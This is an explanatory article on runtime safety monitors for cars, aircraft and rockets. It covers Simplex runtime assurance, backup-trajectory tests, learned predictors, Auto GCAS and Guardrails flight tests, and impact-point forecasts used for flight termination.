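# Real-time learned predictors in runtime safety monitoring of cars, aircraft and missiles

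## What does a runtime safety monitor do, and why must it predict?

A runtime safety monitor is software that watches a machine while it operates and triggers a safe response, such as braking or a pull-up, when danger is near. The machines are cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and missiles, in which software senses and controls physical motion. A car needs distance to brake and a diving aircraft needs height to recover, so the monitor must predict danger, because a response triggered after something has gone wrong usually comes too late.

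Most monitors in service forecast using equations of motion and fixed rules written by engineers. Since at least 2018, researchers have also tried learned predictors, which are models fitted to data. These models forecast future states or whether the machine will break a safety limit. They can predict things for which nobody has good equations, such as what the driver in the next lane will do. However, their errors are harder to bound than those of a physics model, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

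The monitor is one part of a larger design called runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism can override or modify the commands of a controller that nobody has fully verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts. The primary controller carries out the machine's main task, and may be a human pilot, a neural network or any software too complicated to verify. The monitor watches the machine's state and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller has a simple safe command ready at all times, and a switching rule picks which command reaches the actuators. When the primary controller requests a command $u_{des}$ in state $x$, the mechanism passes on a command $u_{act}$ that should be as close to $u_{des}$ as possible while keeping the machine within its limits. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives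 towards the ground, has this structure, with the human pilot as primary controller.

This design is attractive because its safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, and can then replace the primary controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation" and notes that it suits learned controllers well, because they are updated faster than anyone can recertify the whole control loop. The same paper argues that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions it requires.

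Hobbs and colleagues point out that runtime assurance also adds components that can fail, requires more evidence for certifiers, and creates openings for attackers. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They mean it to add confidence in a primary controller that already deserves some, not to justify using an untested one.

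### The Simplex architecture

The design descends from Simplex, an architecture developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the first half of the 1990s. Simplex originally addressed a problem that had little to do with learning, which was that factories and armed forces did not dare to upgrade their old control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi observed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) that the usual protection, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, made the problem worse. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, but if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

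The developers' solution was to run controllers that didn't have to agree with each other, as long as each met the same safety requirements. They divided the machine's possible states into operational states, mishap states (involving damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between. They defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software. The developers reported that performance could improve but not degrade.

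Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The programmer can safely run the fast one, check that the output is in order, which takes little computation, and fall back on the slow one if the output is wrong or late. With a physical machine, there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is correct, so the switch checks the state the command would lead to instead. If that state is still within the backup controller's stability margin, the switch accepts the command, even if it is incorrect. Otherwise, it rejects the command. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation supervised by Sha, generalises Simplex to a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety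 of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's example of a system in service is the Boeing 777, which has a normal and a secondary flight controller, neither of them learned. The normal controller is complex and new, while the secondary one uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

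The unverified half is now often a neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applied Simplex to neural controllers on two physical systems, a rotary inverted pendulum and a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and found that the fallback prevented faults that the learning component would have caused. The software and chips that run neural networks are optimised for average speed, so an output occasionally arrives late. Switching to the fallback can cover for a late command as well as a bad one.

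In these experiments the primary controller is learned but the monitor is not. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used classical control theory to calculate the region from which the backup controller can recover; for the rover, they used a set of limits on its motion. They mention that one could instead train a neural network to estimate the pendulum's region, but advise certifying it in some way first. That caution seems right, since the safety argument depends on the monitor, while the design is meant to tolerate a bad primary controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes using large pretrained models to help construct monitors before operation, but keeps the models themselves outside the trusted part and leaves the work during operation to a Simplex layer.

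### Why checking the present state is not enough

A monitor for ordinary software may only need to check whether a program has broken a safety rule, because it can then halt the program and let other code clean up. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains that this fails for physical machines because they can't undo what they have done and try something else. If the rule is that a car must keep at least one foot from other cars, a monitor that checks only this rule raises no alarm until the gap closes to a foot, when a collision may be unavoidable. A useful monitor checks whether the system is in a much smaller set of states, where the rule holds now and will continue to hold. For the car, this means the gap must be at least as long as its stopping distance.

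Hobbs and colleagues draw the same distinction with a car and a wall. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything. It is in the *constraint set*, the set of states that satisfy every limit at this instant:

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi(x) \ge 0\}$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is a margin, such as the distance left to the wall. The car is outside the *safe set* $C_S$, the part of the constraint set from which a given controller can keep the machine within its limits for all future time. In Simplex runtime assurance, that controller is the backup controller.

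If the car's strongest braking is one unit of deceleration, the safe set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least half the square of the approach speed. On a plot of position against speed, the boundary of this set is a curve that separates the states in which full braking can still prevent a crash from those in which the car has not yet hit the wall but certainly will. The monitor has to intervene before the car crosses that curve, while every current measurement is still normal.

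The safe set depends on both the machine and its backup controller. Worn brakes, for example, shrink a car's safe set even if the obstacles around it stay the same. Overestimating the safe set leads to missed alarms, where the monitor gives no warning before a real violation. Underestimating it leads to false alarms, where the monitor interrupts a manoeuvre that would have ended safely.

### The backup-trajectory test

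For the car and the wall, the boundary of the safe set is a line of algebra. For an aircraft, with many state variables, computing the set in advance is often intractable, and the methods that do work tend to return a set much smaller than the true one. The way around this is to leave the set uncomputed and test only whether the current state belongs to it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write the test as

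$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{\theta\in[0,T]} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \right\}$$

and count the state $x$ as safe when $h_I(x) \ge 0$. It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state the machine would reach after $\theta$ seconds if the backup controller took over now. (This $\varphi_b$ is a trajectory, unrelated to the margin $\varphi$ above.) The monitor obtains it by simulation.
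- $h$ is the margin to the safety limit, negative once the machine is over the limit. The inner minimum is therefore the tightest moment of the whole simulated manoeuvre.
- $T$ is the length of the simulation, and so the prediction horizon of the test.
- $h_b$ is the margin for being inside a *backup set*, a small region, known beforehand, in which the backup controller can hold the machine indefinitely. A car at rest short of the wall is in such a region. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so designers may use a safe circling pattern instead.

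The outer minimum means that both conditions must hold: no violation on the way, and a safe place at the end.

The end condition turns a forecast of a few seconds into a claim about all later time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking 20 metres from a wall, it will crash, but a one-second simulation ends with the car still 4 metres short of the wall, so a test of the margin alone would pass it. With the end condition, the test correctly fails because the car is still moving. A car 30 metres out also fails the one-second test, although it could stop with 5 metres to spare; with a three-second simulation it passes. So a horizon that is too short makes the monitor intervene needlessly, but does not make it unsafe.

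The monitor applies the test one step ahead. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, it computes the state that the primary controller's requested command would produce at the next time step, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the simulation passes, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup controller acts, which is safe because the current state passed the same test one step earlier. As long as the model is accurate, the machine never enters a state from which the backup manoeuvre would fail.

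The simulation has two weaknesses. A computer checks only a finite number of points along the trajectory, so the machine could in principle cross a limit between two of them. Smaller time steps or a slightly tighter limit reduce this risk. The more serious weakness is that a simulated trajectory becomes more sensitive to noise and model error the longer it runs. Designers can shorten the trajectory by finding a larger backup set in advance, which shifts work from operation to design.

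Singletary and colleagues tested this method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and the system gave the backup controller a growing share of authority as $h_I$ fell towards zero instead of switching abruptly. In five flights in September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points, including ones in which the pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits and the edge of the permitted airspace. The measured load overshot its limit by fractions of a g. The team had enforced that limit only by clamping the command, relying on a simplified model of how the aircraft responds, and the real response was more complicated. Nothing in the system is learned, so this error came from a physics model of a well-studied aircraft.

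### Signal temporal logic

A margin such as $h$ covers limits that apply at every instant. Other requirements concern the order and timing of events, for example that an aircraft which strays from its assigned altitude must return within ten seconds. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements of both kinds. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to state what their monitor should check. Its building blocks are inequalities on measured signals, which the user joins with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators for time, chiefly "always" ($G$) and "eventually" ($F$). Suppose two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart for the next ten seconds, and let $d$ be their separation in metres:

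$$G_{[0,10]}\,(d \ge 30)$$

The logic also assigns a score, called robustness, to any recorded or predicted flight. For this formula, the score is the smallest value of $d - 30$ over the ten seconds. If the closest the aircraft come is 34 metres, the score is 4, and if it is 27 metres, the score is −3. A positive score means the flight meets the requirement, and a larger score means it does so by a wider margin. For "eventually", the score is the largest value instead of the smallest, and for "and", it is the smaller of the two scores. The backup-trajectory test is the score of "always within limits for $T$ seconds, and in the backup set at time $T$", computed on a simulated trajectory.

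To score a requirement about the next ten seconds, a monitor needs the signal's values over that time. A learned predictor can supply estimates of them.

### What a learned predictor may forecast

One option is to forecast the machine's own motion. Lindemann and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict future states from those observed so far. The monitor then computes the robustness score on the predicted signal. The network learns from recorded trajectories, so engineers don't need equations of motion. Because it predicts states rather than verdicts, they can also change the requirement without retraining it. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in numerical experiments on an F-16 and a self-driving car.

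A monitor cannot forecast other vehicles by simulating its own vehicle's backup controller. The margin to another aircraft depends on where that aircraft will be during the $T$ seconds, and its pilot is not following a backup manoeuvre that the monitor could simulate. Mitsch and Platzer assume in their collision-avoidance example that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and their proof is sound for intruders that do so. A learned predictor would replace this assumption with motion inferred from recorded traffic, which is more realistic on average but makes it harder to state exactly when the proof applies.

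A third approach predicts whether the system can become unsafe without predicting its trajectory. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) defines a state classifier as a function that returns 1 if the system, starting from the given state, can reach an unsafe state within time $T$, and trains a deep neural network to approximate it from labelled sample states. Computing all the states a system could reach is slow, but as *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) notes, a trained network needs only a single forward pass during operation. The 2021 paper also extends the approach to monitors that receive noisy and incomplete measurements instead of the true state. The classifier's output is harder to inspect than a trajectory because it includes no predicted path that an engineer could compare with what happened next.

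The last kind of forecast concerns the effects of another learned component. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis by camera. One neural network uses the camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. A second network, the monitor, receives the first network's recent outputs, the recent true values of the margin to that limit, and facts about the scene such as cloud cover. From these it forecasts the margin over the coming time steps. It outputs a probability distribution, so it can act on a pessimistic estimate of the margin.

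Sharifi and colleagues forecast the margin rather than the network's errors because many errors are harmless. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck is in no danger if it keeps its distance. The taxiing network made a more dangerous error in many runs, steadily following an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres away from it.

The evidence comes only from simulators, with 1,996 taxiing scenarios in the flight simulator X-Plane and a second case study on lane keeping in a driving simulator. Sharifi and colleagues could not get access to Boeing's taxiing network, so they used a smaller open-source version. In 52% of the scenarios, the part of the run held back for testing contained a breach of the 5-metre limit. Frequent breaches make it easier to train and score a monitor, but a taxiing system fit for service would breach the limit far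 less often. A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in such a test could therefore mean that nearly every alarm in service is false.

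## How do aircraft use forecasts to avoid crashes and stay within limits?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014 and F-35s in 2019. It is meant to prevent accidents in which the aircraft is working properly but the pilot has passed out under high g-forces, lost orientation or become absorbed in a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to accidents of this kind.

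Most of the system's design follows from two requirements. It has to fly the recovery itself, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. It also must not interfere when fighter pilots fly low or dive steeply on purpose.

### From forecast to pull-up

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map and starts its recovery at the last instant. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes the logic of a related system, openGCAS, step by step.

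The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre now. Extending the current flight path instead would predict a crash in every dive, even when the aircraft could still pull up in time. The F-16 system's manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up. openGCAS can also make a climbing turn to either side, because an aircraft that climbs poorly can often turn away from a mountain it could not climb over. Each predicted path is a series of points, each with a latitude, longitude, altitude and estimated position uncertainty.

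Next, the system looks up the terrain under each predicted point. Early systems sensed the ground with radar or lidar, but accurate elevation maps now cover most of the world's land. Since the aircraft may not pass directly over each predicted point, openGCAS draws a circle around the point, with the position uncertainty as the radius, and takes the highest ground inside the circle. It then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to cover errors in the GPS position, the predicted path and the map, and the height the aircraft loses while the computer is working.

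If a predicted path dips into the buffer at any point, openGCAS marks that manoeuvre as no longer safe. It does not act yet if another manoeuvre still works. Only when all three have failed does it command a recovery, and it then flies the one that failed last. For manoeuvre $i$ and point $k$, let $z_{i,k}$ be the predicted altitude, $e_{i,k}$ the highest ground in the circle and $B$ the buffer. The rule amounts to computing

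$$m = \max_i\ \min_k\ \left(z_{i,k} - e_{i,k} - B\right)$$

and acting when $m$ falls below zero. The inner minimum is the tightest point of one manoeuvre, as in the backup-trajectory test. The outer maximum picks the best manoeuvre available, so each extra manoeuvre can only enlarge the safe set and postpone the intervention.

When the system acts, the predicted path of the chosen manoeuvre clears the mapped ground by almost exactly $B$, so this buffer is the main protection against forecast errors. The rule also has no counterpart to the backup set. It relies on each manoeuvre ending in a climb and doesn't check terrain beyond the last predicted point.

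Before sending the command, openGCAS checks its own equipment. It stays passive if, for example, the attitude sensor has failed, even when it predicts a crash. It also stays passive when it detects that the aircraft is landing. Its first priority is to avoid causing harm through a malfunction, and its second is to stay out of the way of normal flying. Both come before preventing a collision, because the system runs on every flight but is very rarely needed, and seizing the controls by mistake can crash an aircraft that was in no danger.

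### The rescue of May 2016

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona at more than 400 knots passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. According to Edwards AFB, where the Air Force had tested Auto GCAS, the student came from an allied country and was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

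Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the student passed 12,500 feet and repeated the call more urgently at 11,000. At about the same time, a recorded voice in the student's cockpit was warning about altitude. The instructor shouted the command a third time at 9,000 feet, just as Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

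The aircraft descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so 3,000 feet was roughly three seconds of falling. The instructor had recognised the danger several seconds before the system acted, but could not fly the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS could also have acted earlier, but did not because a conscious pilot could still have recovered from the same dive, and an automatic pull-up would have interrupted that pilot.

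The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports a slightly higher count from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli arm, put it at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots in December 2026, when he announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

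These saves are evidence from service, which is rare in this subject. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but that figure is an estimate, not a count. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for its fighters, the system's developers flew 103 test flights before it entered service, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. They finished those tests in 2010, well before the recent work on neural predictors, and Auto GCAS uses no neural network.

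Extending the method to mid-air collisions is harder because the other aircraft, unlike the ground, moves, and its pilot may turn at any moment. The Air Force Research Laboratory built Auto ICAS to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, and flight-tested it in 2017. The two aircraft exchange their position, speed and altitude over a data link, rather than inferring what the other will do from its past motion. In an article that predates tests planned for summer 2022, the laboratory said that the algorithms were ready but that no suitable link existed for operational use. The link needed encryption and high data rates, and the one used in testing could not go into service.

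### Fitting the trajectory model

A ground collision system must predict how its own aircraft will move during the escape. The FAA VAIL Project describes how to do this with data. Engineers first record many runs of the manoeuvre, either in a simulator or in flight. The system's autopilot should fly these runs if the finished system will fly the recovery automatically. If it will only give a warning, a pilot should fly them, because pilots pull up differently from an autopilot.

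The engineers then build a model that reproduces the recorded paths. For openGCAS, the model takes 14 inputs, including bank angle, vertical speed, airspeed, wind, weight and air density. The engineers fit the model to some of the runs (the learning data) and hold back the rest as verification data. A model that has fitted chance patterns in the learning data too closely will do worse on the verification data, so the engineers can detect overfitting.

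This model arguably meets the definition of a learned predictor, since it is fitted to data and forecasts future states. But its task is much easier than that of a network that forecasts what another driver will do, because it predicts one scripted manoeuvre, flown by a known autopilot in a known type of aircraft, and engineers can repeat the manoeuvre to collect more data. The terrain map is also measured data, while engineers choose the fixed buffer and the fixed rule for acting.

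### Protection and nuisance

The required accuracy of the trajectory model depends on two demands, which engineers call protection and nuisance. Protection is the ability to detect and prevent a real collision. A nuisance is an intervention the pilot did not need. The system acts too late if the model predicts a sharper pull-up than the aircraft can make, and too early if it predicts a more sluggish one.

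A larger buffer protects against the first error but causes more nuisance activations, and how many more depends heavily on how the aircraft is flying. In a dive at 900 feet per second, adding 200 feet to the buffer makes the system act about a fifth of a second earlier, which hardly any pilot would mind. But a light aircraft descending to a runway at 500 feet per minute spends its last 24 seconds before touchdown within 200 feet of the ground, so the system would interrupt every such landing unless it had some way of recognising one.

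Nuisance activations matter partly because pilots must be willing to leave the system on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on pull-ups that resembled what they would have done themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

A ground collision avoidance system could save more lives in small private aircraft than in fighters. In the United States, accidents in general aviation, which is largely small personal aircraft, killed 414 people in 2019. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, a report for the US transport department, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) estimate that such a system, properly used, might prevent up to a quarter of the fatal accidents. They test a NASA system tuned for the Cessna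 172, a common four-seat aircraft, and measure protection and nuisance separately.

Hook and colleagues built an autopilot to fly the recoveries, tuned NASA's trajectory model to match a simulated Cessna, and ran more than 60,000 randomly generated scenarios over real terrain. The overall protection rate, meaning the share of recoveries in which the simulated aircraft cleared the ground, was 98.45%. Many of the failures occurred in very mountainous terrain at close to stall speed, when an aircraft has little spare energy to climb or turn.

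They also compared the predicted paths directly with the simulated ones, while varying speed, bank angle, vertical speed, weight, wind and altitude. Their measure was the excess deviation, meaning the distance by which the aircraft strayed from the prediction beyond an acceptable amount. This is a sensible criterion, because the system checks the terrain only along the predicted path. If the aircraft flies elsewhere, it may meet ground that nobody looked up. The model was accurate in most conditions but drifted from the true path in left turns. The same weakness appeared in the full simulation:

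| Recovery manoeuvre | Protection rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 98.78% | 1.22% |
| Straight climb | 97.65% | 2.35% |
| Climbing left turn | 96.61% | 3.39% |

Left turns failed nearly three times as often as right turns. This difference is consistent with the prediction error but does not prove that the error caused it, because the system may choose left turns in harder situations.

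To test for nuisance interventions, Hook and colleagues replayed recordings of real flights through the software and checked when it would have intervened. The recordings were more than 3,000 hours of position reports that aircraft broadcast by radio, collected from over 8,000 flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California. These broadcasts contain only position, altitude and ground speed, so the team used another model to reconstruct the bank angle and the other quantities the system needs.

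The software would have activated unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the flights. The great majority of these activations occurred near the airport, although the software already suppressed activations around runways. Pilots practising repeated landings set it off, as did a pilot practising an emergency landing. A wrong elevation in the broadcast data caused at least one activation.

Hook and colleagues call this result marginally acceptable, which seems generous. As they point out, a sudden pull-up close to a runway can itself be dangerous, and few private pilots would tolerate an intervention on every third flight. But the airport had a lot of training traffic, and the problem looks fixable. In the simulations, most activations happened while the aircraft still had a comfortable gap above the terrain, so the system could often act later and remain safe. The 98.45% and the 34% come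 from the same tuning and need to be judged together. Nobody has yet shown what protection rate would remain if the system were retuned to eliminate nuisance activations.

Adding manoeuvres can reduce nuisances without shrinking the buffer. In 2012, NASA flew a miniature version of the system on a small unmanned aircraft, with the software running on a phone on board. Unmanned Systems Technology's *nasa successfully test auto gcas on small uavs* (2012) reports that the version with several escape paths had noticeably fewer nuisances than the version with one. This agrees with the rule above, since a second escape path lets the system wait longer. However, the report gives no rates, and with no pilot on board, the flights could not show whether a pilot would find the system annoying. The NASA team also used the flights to collect data on how terrain affects the wind, another source of error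 in the predicted path.

### Guardrails, which shares control with the pilot

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. This suits a pilot who has passed out, but it would be awkward for one who wants to fly for minutes at a time along a limit such as the lowest permitted altitude. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62 VISTA in September 2024, takes over gradually. A human pilot flew all five flights and all fourteen test points, although the VISTA can also fly under AI control.

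Guardrails sends the aircraft a weighted average of two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\,\max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

$h_I$ is the result of the backup-trajectory test and is positive when the aircraft could still escape within its limits. Far from any limit, $h_I$ is large, the backup controller's share of control $\lambda$ is almost zero, and the pilot flies as usual. As the aircraft nears a limit, $\lambda$ doubles each time $h_I$ falls by a fixed amount, until the backup controller has full control at $h_I = 0$, where $\lambda$ is 1. The designers choose $\beta$, which sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the backup controller's share becomes significant.

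A mixture of a safe command and an unsafe one is not necessarily safe, but the guarantee depends only on what happens at the boundary of the safe set. There the pilot's command has no weight, and the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft inside the set by definition. The aircraft can therefore reach the boundary but not cross it, provided it behaves as the model predicts.

The blending also requires less computation than some related methods, which solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the pilot's. When these methods use a simulated backup trajectory, they must work out how $h_I$ changes with every state variable, which takes a lot of computation for a detailed aircraft model. Guardrails needs only the value of $h_I$.

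#### The model and its horizon

The forecast comes from a physics model with eight state variables, namely the three angles of the aircraft's attitude, its north and east position, its altitude, its roll rate and its load factor (the g-force on the pilot). Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a point mass, ignore the wind, and assume that it always moves exactly where its nose points. Two of the equations show how simple the model is:

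$$\dot H = V_T \sin\theta, \qquad \dot N_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z}$$

In the first equation, the altitude $H$ changes with the airspeed $V_T$ and the pitch angle $\theta$. In the second, the load factor $N_z$ moves towards the commanded value $u_z$ at a rate set by the time constant $\tau_z$, so it can approach the command but never overshoot it. The team therefore relied on capping the command to enforce the g-limits. Small overshoots followed, and the team suggests preventing them by either leaving an extra margin below the limit or using a fuller model of how the aircraft responds.

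Singletary and colleagues publish no figure for the prediction horizon or the update rate, but the backup manoeuvre gives an idea of the horizon. The simulation has to reach the end of a 180-degree turn, and the rate of a level turn at bank angle $\phi$ is

$$\dot\psi = \frac{g}{V_T}\tan\phi$$

At an illustrative speed of 400 knots, an aircraft takes about 38 seconds to turn through half a circle at a 60-degree bank and 18 seconds at 75 degrees. The steeper turn subjects the pilot to almost 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit in these tests. The horizon must therefore have been some tens of seconds, unless the aircraft flew much more slowly. Ignoring the wind is a noticeable simplification over that time, since a steady 20-knot crosswind would shift the aircraft by almost 400 metres in 38 seconds.

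#### Results against each limit

| Limit | Value | How Guardrails enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Cap on the command | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Blending | Held, with some bouncing near the floor |
| Edge of permitted airspace | A straight boundary | Blending, with the margin measured as time to collision | Held |

When several limits applied at once, Guardrails used the smallest margin. In the altitude test, the pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to push through the ceiling, then later through the floor. The value of $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and $\lambda$ dropped quickly whenever the pilot turned away from the limit.

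The test of the airspace boundary was more demanding because Guardrails had to coordinate roll and pitch. The pilot flew straight at the boundary, and after about 25 seconds the system began banking the aircraft to turn it parallel to the boundary. For about the next half minute, the pilot tried aggressively to roll back towards the boundary, but $\lambda$ was by then close to 1 and the aircraft hardly responded. In a later test that combined all three kinds of limit, the pilot flew aggressively towards the boundary while descending towards the floor, then pulled up hard. Guardrails let the aircraft climb but limited the command to 4 g.

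The blending caused the bouncing near the floor. As the pilot pushed down, the margin shrank and the backup controller pushed back. When the margin grew again, control returned to the pilot, who was still pushing down. A steeper blending function would reduce the oscillation but take more control from the pilot near the limit, and the team preferred to leave the pilot in charge. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a danger none of the enforced limits covered. The team proposes adding limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow.

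No part of Guardrails is learned, and the team tuned the backup controller by simulation and by asking pilots how the manoeuvre felt. The flights are good evidence that the method can keep a real fighter within altitude and airspace limits even when the pilot is trying to break them. They are much weaker evidence about how often the system intervenes needlessly, since the pilots were mostly trying to trigger it. Replaying ordinary flights through Guardrails, as Hook and colleagues did with NASA's system, would show how often it takes control from a pilot who was about to turn away anyway.

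## How do missile and rocket ranges use forecasts to end an unsafe flight?

When a rocket veers off course during launch, the usual safe response is to end the flight while the wreckage will still fall where it can't hurt anyone, because a rocket has no equivalent of an aircraft's pull-up. Ranges, the sites that launch rockets and test missiles, call this flight termination. It involves stopping the thrust or breaking up the vehicle with explosive charges. In November 2023, for example, the US Air Force deliberately destroyed an unarmed intercontinental ballistic missile when something went wrong in a test launch from California, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023).

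Traditionally, people on the ground decide whether to end a flight, as *Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Ferrell, Santuro and colleagues, 2004) describes. Radar and sensors on the vehicle send tracking data to a control centre, where safety staff compare the flight with mission rules. If the vehicle breaks a rule that calls for termination, they send a radio command that sets off explosive charges on board. The range needs transmitters at several sites to keep the vehicle within reach of the signal throughout its climb.

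An autonomous flight termination system on board the rocket tracks its flight and uses a set of rules to decide whether to end it. NASA's Kennedy Space Center and Wallops Flight Facility developed a prototype in the 2000s to shorten reaction time and allow launches from remote places without radar, transmitters or trained operators. In runtime assurance terms, the rocket's own guidance is the primary controller, and termination takes the place of the backup controller. Range safety officials supply the rules, and the prototype has no learned components.

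### The instantaneous impact point

The main forecast is the instantaneous impact point, the place where the vehicle would land if its thrust stopped now. Like the backup-trajectory test, it simulates the safety response, here cutting thrust, instead of extending the current flight. The vehicle will crash once thrust stops, so the monitor only has to check where. A state is safe if the wreckage would miss every protected area.

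In the simplest version, the vehicle falls through a vacuum over flat ground. If it is at height $h$, climbing at speed $v_z$ and moving horizontally at speed $v_x$, the remaining flight time and the distance to the impact point are

$$t_f = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g}, \qquad d = v_x\,t_f$$

Real systems use a curved Earth, where the falling vehicle follows part of an elliptical orbit, but a flat-Earth calculation is enough to show how the impact point responds to a change in speed. A rocket 30 km up, climbing at 1,000 metres per second and moving horizontally at 500 metres per second, would fall for about 230 seconds and land 115 km further on. If the engine adds 30 metres per second of horizontal speed over the next second while the climb rate stays the same, the impact point moves nearly 8 km, although the rocket itself moves only half a kilometre horizontally.

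This is because any change in horizontal speed acts over the whole fall. It also makes the forecast sensitive to navigation errors. An error of 1 metre per second in the measured horizontal speed shifts the predicted impact by 230 metres.

### Why a vacuum impact point is not enough

A later NASA presentation by Simpson, titled *Autonomous Flight Safety System* like the 2004 paper, lists among the project's key concepts that a simple vacuum impact point "is not enough for safety decisions". It gives no reasons, but the physics and the project's own rules suggest several.

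Air slows the falling vehicle. The deceleration from drag is

$$a = \frac{\rho v^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{m}{C_d A}$$

where $\rho$ is the air density, $v$ the speed through the air, $m$ the mass, $C_d$ the drag coefficient and $A$ the frontal area. The quantity $\beta$, called the ballistic coefficient, is high for a compact engine and low for a loose panel. In a vacuum, both would land together if they started with the same position and velocity. In air, the panel lands well short of the engine, and an explosion scatters the pieces further by giving them different velocities. The forecast therefore has to cover an area and not just a point.

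A vacuum forecast errs on the safe side when the protected area lies ahead of the rocket, because the debris will normally fall short of the predicted point. It can be dangerously wrong about land that the predicted impact point has just passed, since it may show the wreckage clearing an island that the lighter pieces would hit.

Wind matters most for the same light pieces. Near sea level, a panel with a ballistic coefficient of 50 kg per square metre falls at about 28 metres per second, while an engine with a coefficient of 5,000 falls at about 280. In a wind of 15 metres per second, the panel drifts roughly 530 metres during the last kilometre of its fall, and the engine drifts at most about 50.

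Reaction delay is a separate problem, because the impact point keeps moving until the thrust actually stops. For the rocket above, a delay of half a second costs about 4 km and a delay of three seconds about 24 km. The line at which the system decides to terminate must therefore lie outside the protected area by at least

$$D = v_{IP}\,\tau + r + e$$

where $v_{IP}$ is the speed of the impact point towards the area, $\tau$ the total delay, $r$ the spread of the debris in that direction and $e$ the forecast error. A shorter delay lets the range allow more room for normal flight without exposing the public to more risk.

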